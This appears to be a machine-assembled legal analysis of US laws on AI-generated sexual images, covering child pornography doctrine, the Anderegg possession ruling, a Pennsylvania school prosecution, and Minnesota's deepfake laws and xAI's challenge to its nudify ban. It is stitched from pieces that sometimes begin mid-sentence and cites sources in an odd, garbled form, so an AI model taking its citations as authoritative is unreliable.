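Since 2024, a single definition in South Dakota's child pornography law has covered images of a real minor altered to appear in a sexual act, a figure indistinguishable from a real minor, and a real adult altered to look like a minor. Few cases will depend on the last category, but it rules out the defense that a picture shows only a grown woman whom software has made younger.

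A photorealistic image of an invented child is clearly a crime in Texas, Florida and South Dakota, but it is doubtful that Louisiana's deepfake law covers one. Whether the First Amendment allows these bans depends on what the image shows.

### A real child's face

States have the most freedom to ban sexual images of minors when the child is real. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban sexual images of children even when the images are not obscene. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a copy of an appeals court opinion, reviews the Court's reasons: making the images abuses a child, the images are a permanent record of the abuse and do further harm as they circulate, and the trade gives people a motive to make more. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court also let states punish possession at home.

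A face swap does not fit this reasoning perfectly, since its maker may never have touched the child, but a real child still suffers when the image circulates. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the reasoning covers face swaps, though it remarked in 2002 that altered pictures of real children "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to the images in *Ferber*.

Most lower courts have upheld convictions. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), the federal appeals court that covers Texas affirmed the conviction of a man who had put his grandchildren's faces on the bodies of adults having sex. In the main contrary decision, *State v. Zidel* (2008), New Hampshire's highest court threw out the possession convictions of a man who had put campers' heads on adults' bodies and had not shared the pictures. A Texas prosecution of the student who sent the 16-year-old's picture to friends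 therefore looks safe from a free-speech challenge. A case against someone who made a picture and kept it is a little less safe.

### An invented but realistic child

The leading case on computer-generated images of minors goes against the states. A 1996 federal law banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, whether or not it was obscene. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because *Ferber* rested on the harm to the children used in production, and no children are used to make a computer-generated image.

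The government had argued that such images help abusers seduce children, encourage abusers to offend, and make it harder to prosecute people over real photographs. The Court answered that the state cannot ban speech fit for adults because a child might see it, or because it might encourage crime later. It rejected the argument about prosecutions because the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech. A year later, the Illinois Supreme Court relied on the decision in *People v. Alexander* to strike down part of that state's child pornography law.

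The Supreme Court's 2002 decision is a serious problem for Texas's rule on computer-generated children and for Florida's statute, since neither requires the image to be obscene. Defenders can reply that the 1996 law in that case was much broader and could reach a film with a youthful-looking adult actor, while these laws cover only images that pass for real children. They can add that the difficulty of telling real images from generated ones was largely a prediction in 2002 and is now routine. Those are good arguments for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider, but a trial judge who applies the 2002 decision as written would have trouble accepting them.

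Prosecutors can more safely charge the image as obscene. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether or not a real child is involved, and a jury would probably find most photorealistic pictures of young children in sexual acts obscene. In Texas, prosecutors would bring this charge under § 43.235.

### Drawings and other obscene works

By the same reasoning, a state may punish the sale or distribution of a cartoon if the cartoon is obscene. The obscenity requirement matters more for cartoons because a drawing with a serious artistic or literary purpose is protected.

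Defendants still contest these prosecutions. In March 2026, Hall and Carpenter's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asked the Supreme Court to hold that a federal obscenity law could not apply to their client's hand-drawn cartoon, which showed no real or real-looking person.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for having obscene films at home. The Court made an exception for images of real children in *Osborne*, but left open whether the exception also covers obscene images of children who do not exist. Steven Anderegg's case has now tested that question.

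### *United States v. Anderegg*

The government alleges that Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children, and that he sent some to a minor on Instagram. Prosecutors charged him under a federal obscenity law with producing, distributing and possessing the images and with sending some to a minor. They concede that no image in the charges shows a real child or can be linked to one.

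The trial judge dismissed the possession charge in 2025, and the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed on August 25, 2026. Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, wrote for the court that *Stanley* protects possessing obscene material at home and that the Supreme Court, in *Free Speech Coalition*, had already rejected the government's reasons for an exception. Judge Lee had "some concerns" about where those cases draw the line now that generated images look real, but said that only the Supreme Court could move it. Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reported that a concurring judge also thought more guidance would help.

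The other three charges stand, so the decision does not protect someone who shares such images. The production charge shows that prosecutors may not need to rely on possession even when a defendant shared nothing. *Stanley* also may not protect a person who downloads the images. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* describes a 2008 ruling in which another federal appeals court upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime by computer because *Stanley* covers only possession at home.

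The ruling is binding in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) called it a potential constitutional test for Texas law, and § 43.235 has the same weakness because it bans possession with no exception for the home. But the Seventh Circuit ruled only on Anderegg's circumstances and did not strike down the federal statute. A Texas court that followed the ruling could dismiss some possession cases and leave the rest of § 43.235 in force. Calvert's *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (November 2026) argued that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

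### The Lancaster school case

Most school cases involve real classmates, so they seldom raise these constitutional doubts. In December 2024 prosecutors in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, charged two boys over AI-generated nudes of girls, most of them students at Lancaster Country Day School. The district attorney counted 347 images and videos of 60 girls. Each boy faced 59 counts of sexual abuse of children, a felony under Pennsylvania's child pornography statute, and other charges. The case went to juvenile court, which can order supervision, treatment or confinement but not an adult prison term.

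Pennsylvania had passed a law expressly covering AI-generated CSAM that October, but only after the boys made the images, so prosecutors had to use the older statute. The state's reporting rules also had a gap. The school had received a tip through a state hotline in November 2023, months before the police learned of the images. The district attorney brought no charges against school officials for failing to pass it on, after concluding that the state's reporting law did not require them to.

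### Should it be a felony when the offender is also a minor?

Supporters of felony charges can point first to the harm to the person depicted. A 15-year-old girl is no less humiliated when a boy in her class makes the picture than when a stranger does, and the boy can spread it through her school faster. A serious charge also makes it easier for police to justify seizing phones and finding out who has copies. Supporters can add that juvenile court already takes the offender's age into account.

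Legislatures wrote child pornography laws with adults who exploit children in mind, and the penalties reflect that. In Texas, they increase with the number of images. Promoting ten images of a real child is a first-degree felony, and promoting fifty carries a minimum sentence of 15 years. The number of images may help show how serious an adult collector's offense is, but a nudify tool can turn a class photograph into dozens of fakes in an afternoon. A conviction can also put the offender on the sex offender registry, though Texas judges can excuse juveniles from registering. If classmates believe that telling a teacher will get a friend registered as a sex offender, some will keep quiet.

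Texas tries 17-year-olds as adults, so a 17-year-old who makes a fake of a 16-year-old classmate could go to prison. SB 1621 has a defense for defendants no more than two years older than the depicted child, but it applies only to computer-generated children, so it would not cover a fake of a real classmate. It might cover an image of an imaginary teenager, if a court could determine the teenager's age.

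Texas also has a milder offense, § 43.261, for minors who send sexual images of minors to each other, including AI-made images. The basic penalty is a fine of up to $500, with possible jail time if the sender meant to harass or embarrass someone. This offense fits a student who sent one picture as a joke much better than a felony does. But it does not replace the heavier crimes, so a prosecutor can choose between this charge and one that carries up to 20 years in prison. A legislature could narrow that choice by reserving felonies for minors who make threats, sell images or continue after a warning.

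## Minnesota's two laws and the First Amendment

Minnesota created both a crime and a right to sue in a 2023 act, HF 1370. In 2026 the state became the first to ban nudify tools themselves, and xAI sued to stop the ban.

### The 2023 crime and right to sue

HF 1370 closely resembles Minnesota's laws on real intimate images, according to Johnson and Davis (2023), in *Establishing a cause of action and criminal violations*, a summary from the state House's research staff. The crime is Minnesota Statutes § 617.262. The enacted text, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 58*, requires proof of all of the following:

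- The defendant intentionally disseminated the deepfake. Sending it to one person other than the depicted person is enough.
- The deepfake is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows someone's speech or conduct.
- It shows the depicted person in a sexual act, or with intimate parts that are artificial or someone else's.
- The depicted person is identifiable from the deepfake or from personal information displayed with it, such as a name or social media account.
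- The defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that the depicted person did not consent to the dissemination.

The basic crime requires no purpose to harm anyone and is a gross misdemeanor, with a maximum of 364 days in jail. The maximum rises to three years in prison if the defendant meant to harass the depicted person or make a profit, posted the deepfake on a website, or ran a site or app to disseminate it. It also rises to three years if the depicted person lost money because the deepfake was disseminated, if the defendant got the deepfake through certain crimes such as theft or hacking, or if the defendant had an earlier conviction under the same chapter. Since posting on any website is enough for the higher maximum, the lower one mainly matters for private messages.

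The student who sent the fake nude as a joke would be guilty of the basic crime. A friend who forwarded it probably would be too. If the classmate missed paid work because of the picture, the student could face the three-year maximum even without having foreseen the missed work. Making the picture without sharing it is not a crime under this section.

Unusually, the right to sue, in § 604.32, has a stricter intent requirement than the crime. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant actually knew the depicted person did not consent to "public dissemination". The student plainly knew, but could argue, as in California, that three friends are not the public. A winning plaintiff can recover their losses (including for mental anguish), the defendant's profits, attorney fees and a civil penalty of up to $100,000. Johnson and Davis give $10,000, but the enacted text sets the maximum at $100,000.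 The penalty goes to the plaintiff, and the law sets no minimum.

Both sections have exceptions for police work, court proceedings, medical treatment and research. The criminal section also exempts a deepfake that relates to a matter of public interest if distributing it serves a lawful public purpose. To use the equivalent exception in a lawsuit, the defendant must also have clearly labeled the image as a deepfake and tried in good faith to prevent its further spread. A journalist who published an unlabeled fake to expose its maker might therefore escape prosecution but lose a lawsuit.

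### Four rulings on real intimate images

No appellate court appears to have decided whether a state may ban sexual deepfakes of adults. The closest precedents are rulings on real images.

Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail. A content-neutral law gets intermediate scrutiny, under which the state needs only a substantial interest and must not burden much more speech than necessary. A challenger can also argue that a law is overbroad, meaning that it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it can constitutionally forbid. A court that agrees can strike down the whole law, even if the state could constitutionally have punished the challenger.

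Four state high courts upheld intimate-image laws:

| Case | Test | Purpose to harm required? | Expectation of privacy required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. VanBuren* (Vermont, 2018) | Strict | Yes | Yes, as the court read the law |
| *People v. Austin* (Illinois, 2019) | Intermediate | No | Yes |
| *State v. Casillas* (Minnesota, 2020) | Strict | No | Yes |
| *Ex parte Jones* (Texas, 2021) | Strict | No, but harm had to result | Yes |

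All four courts relied heavily on privacy. In *VanBuren*, Vermont's court saw no constitutional difference between a ban on disclosing someone's nude pictures and bans on disclosing other private information, such as health records. The court also relied on the law's requirement that the person disclosing the pictures act with a purpose to harm.

In *Austin*, a woman had sent her former fiancé's relatives nude pictures of the neighbor he was having an affair with. The Illinois court upheld the law without any such requirement. It treated the law as a content-neutral privacy rule because liability depended on how the defendant got the image and whether the person depicted had agreed to its release. Two justices dissented and would have applied strict scrutiny. Their reading seems better, since nobody can tell whether the law applies without looking at what the picture shows.

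*Casillas* matters most for HF 1370. Minnesota's court held that the state's law on real images passed strict scrutiny because it protected people from a serious invasion of privacy and was narrow enough. One limit required the defendant to know, or have reason to know, that the depicted person reasonably expected privacy. HF 1370 has no such requirement, which would make little sense for a picture of something that never happened. In *Jones*, the Texas court upheld that state's law only after reading it narrowly, so that a person who innocently passed on an image would not be guilty. The *Jones* opinion is unpublished and has little weight as precedent.

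### Does the privacy reasoning cover a fake?

A fake nude reveals nothing private about the person's real body, so a state can't defend a law against it simply by citing *Casillas* and claiming to protect private information.

But the four courts cared about secrecy largely because of what exposure does to people, and a convincing fake does much of the same harm. Megan Hurley, one of three women who told Minnesota legislators about fakes that a man they trusted had made of them, had never taken or exchanged a nude picture, yet she missed two months of work and went into debt. Consent also matters in much the same way, because in both cases someone has made a person's body, or what looks like it, into sexual material for others without asking. *Austin* and *VanBuren* also relied on the principle that speech on purely private matters gets less protection, which applies equally to a fake of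 a classmate.

Defamation law also supports the state. A realistic fake implies something false about the person depicted, and states have long allowed people to sue over false statements that damage their reputations. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals and held that speech doesn't lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. But the justices distinguished lies that cause a legally recognized harm, as in defamation and fraud, and a fake nude that passes for real is much closer to those than to a false claim about a medal.

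The defamation argument is much weaker for a clearly labeled fake, because a viewer who knows that the picture is fake is not misled. The state then has to rely on dignity alone, arguing that people have a right not to appear in sexual pictures even when nobody is deceived. That argument may be enough when the picture shows a classmate, but it is harder to defend when it shows a politician, because in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) the Supreme Court protected a crude sexual parody of a famous preacher that no reasonable reader would have taken as fact.

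Minnesota's realism test reduces this problem, since a cartoon or an obvious joke falls outside it. A prominent label might also take a picture outside the test, though HF 1370, unlike the California and Texas laws, does not settle this. But someone else can remove a label, as happened in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to the election-deepfake crime that HF 1370 also created. The trial court found that a video by Christopher Kohls, a political satirist, was not a parody once Elon Musk had reposted it without its parody label, according to *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota's Anti-"Deepfakes" Law* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog. The state had argued that the video was obviously a parody. A satirist can't be sure what is safe to post if a state and a judge can disagree about whether a video is a parody.

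The rulings on election deepfakes otherwise offer little guidance on sexual ones. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, refused in February 2026 to block the state's election-deepfake law because a legislator who had reposted the video waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez applied strict scrutiny to a California law on deceptive election content and struck it down. A court might well apply the same test to a sexual-deepfake law, but the result could easily differ because political speech gets the strongest protection.

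HF 1370's "reasonably should know" wording is another possible weakness because it sets a negligence standard. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state must prove at least recklessness to punish someone for a threat. *Casillas* had accepted the negligence wording three years earlier. A defendant could argue that *Counterman* now requires more, at least for someone who only forwarded a picture, though this would hardly help the student who made the picture.

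A conviction of the student would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. The classmate is a private person, the picture is realistic, and it adds nothing to public debate. A challenger would have a much better case with a labeled fake of a senator.

### The 2026 ban, clause by clause

HF 1370 did not cover making a fake, and it gave people like Hurley no claim against the company whose software made the picture. The legislature responded with HF 1606, now § 325E.91, which passed 197 to 1 with the support of the ACLU of Minnesota and took effect on August 1, 2026.

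As enacted, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72* applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service. They must not let a user access, download or use it to nudify an image, and must not nudify one on a user's behalf. Nobody may advertise or promote such a service. A user who requests such an image does not violate the ban. The ban also covers general-purpose chatbots, which the presumption against operators in California's AB 621 does not.

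A service "nudifies" an image if it alters or generates the image to show an intimate part that was not in "an original unaltered image or video" of an identifiable person. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to the identifiable person. The definition does not mention sexual acts, so a fake sex scene that shows no intimate part falls outside it. It is unclear whether the ban covers a picture generated from a typed name, since there may be no original image to compare it with.

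The act takes its definition of "intimate parts" from § 609.341, part of Minnesota's law on sexual assault, which lists the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast of a human being. The list is sensible for unwanted touching but very broad for pictures. An ordinary swimsuit can show the inner thigh, and a man's bare chest might count as a "breast".

The ban has no exception for consent or public interest. An app's owner can be penalized even when an adult uses the app to create a nude image from a photograph of themselves. The 2023 law applies only without consent and exempts some matters of public interest.

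The ban exempts a service that requires the user's technical skill to nudify an image. The act defines this as the substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment in directing, shaping or controlling the output. Editing a photograph by hand in Photoshop presumably involves such skill, unlike pressing an "undress" button. It's harder to classify a program that takes skill to install but then needs only a short prompt.

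The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The depicted person can sue for punitive damages, attorney fees, a court order and up to three times their actual damages. Neither has to prove that the company knew what its user was doing. The act has no defense like the one in Texas for developers that take precautions, and it leaves Section 230 protection unchanged.

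If the student had used a simple nudify app, the classmate could sue the app's owner under § 325E.91 and the student under the 2023 law.

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI, Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported.

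xAI accepts that Minnesota may try to stop people from sharing fake nudes of others without consent, but argues that the ban is a content-based restriction that goes much too far. Its objections appear in the state's reply, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The ban covers pictures with no nudity, and pictures that the depicted person wanted. It has no exception for political, journalistic, artistic or medical work. It also punishes companies that forbid nudification and try to prevent it. xAI says that the 2023 Minnesota law and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act address the harm with less restriction on speech.

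The state replied that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because Grok's image generator is a tool and the users create the pictures. It said xAI cannot assert those users' rights either, since it bans them for the same conduct it would be defending. The state also argued that the ban is content-neutral because it regulates what a tool can do, and that it would survive strict scrutiny anyway. It said laws against sharing come too late, because the injury to dignity happens when the tool makes the picture, and more than half of victims never learn who did it.

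The point about timing is the state's best answer to xAI's proposed alternatives. xAI said it suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for child exploitation in 2026, while the older laws were in force. The claim of content neutrality is less convincing, for the same reason as in *Austin*. The ban allows Grok to add a hat to a photograph but not a bare breast, so whether the ban applies depends on what the picture shows.

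The state also helped xAI's overbreadth argument somewhat by saying that the ban would cover a picture that puts a fully clothed person in a Speedo. In response to xAI's example of a male politician shown as a shirtless strongman, the state first said that a satirist could make the picture with a program like Photoshop instead. It then argued that the realism test exempts parody altogether. But a realistic picture can make a satirical point, and the option of using other software does not explain why the ban needs to cover the picture.

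None of this means that the ban is overbroad as a whole. xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its lawful ones, and the state pointed out that xAI had offered a few examples and no figures. Illegal images of children and nonconsensual fakes may make up most of what the ban covers. But the state overstated *Casillas* when it cited the case for the claim that "revenge porn" is unprotected speech. The court upheld a law under strict scrutiny and did not hold that the images were unprotected.

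The lack of an intent requirement may be the ban's most serious problem. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court threw out a bookseller's conviction under an obscenity ordinance that did not require him to know what was in the book. The Court reasoned that booksellers would then refuse to stock anything they had not inspected. An AI company facing $500,000 per picture could block many lawful images to be safe. The comparison is imperfect because Grok produces the picture, while a bookseller only sells the book. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) suggests that the appeal may settle what state of mind the First Amendment requires before an AI company is liable.

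### What the courts have decided so far

Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31 to block the ban before it took effect. He reasoned in *Order* (2026) that xAI's wait of nearly three months after the governor signed the ban suggested that the harm was not immediate. On September 4 he denied a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement for the rest of the lawsuit. He again relied on the delay, found no irreparable harm, and said that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) noted.

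xAI appealed the same day. Frank refused to suspend the ban during the appeal, but on October 2 the Eighth Circuit did so, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which cites CBS Minnesota.

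Courts usually grant such an order only if the appeal has some prospect of success, so this one is a modest sign in xAI's favor. The judges may have doubted the ban itself, or they may have disagreed only with Frank's view of the delay. The order does not strike down the ban, and the criminal offense and right to sue created in 2023 remain in force.

It is also unclear whom the order protects. News reports describe the whole law as on hold, but xAI asked Frank to bar enforcement only against itself, and Ellison is the only defendant. Operators of other nudify sites may still be at risk, and people depicted might still be able to sue.

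The appeal was still pending on November 4, when Kosseff wrote about it. The Eighth Circuit could rule on the First Amendment, or it could decide only whether xAI waited too long and leave the constitutional question to Frank.
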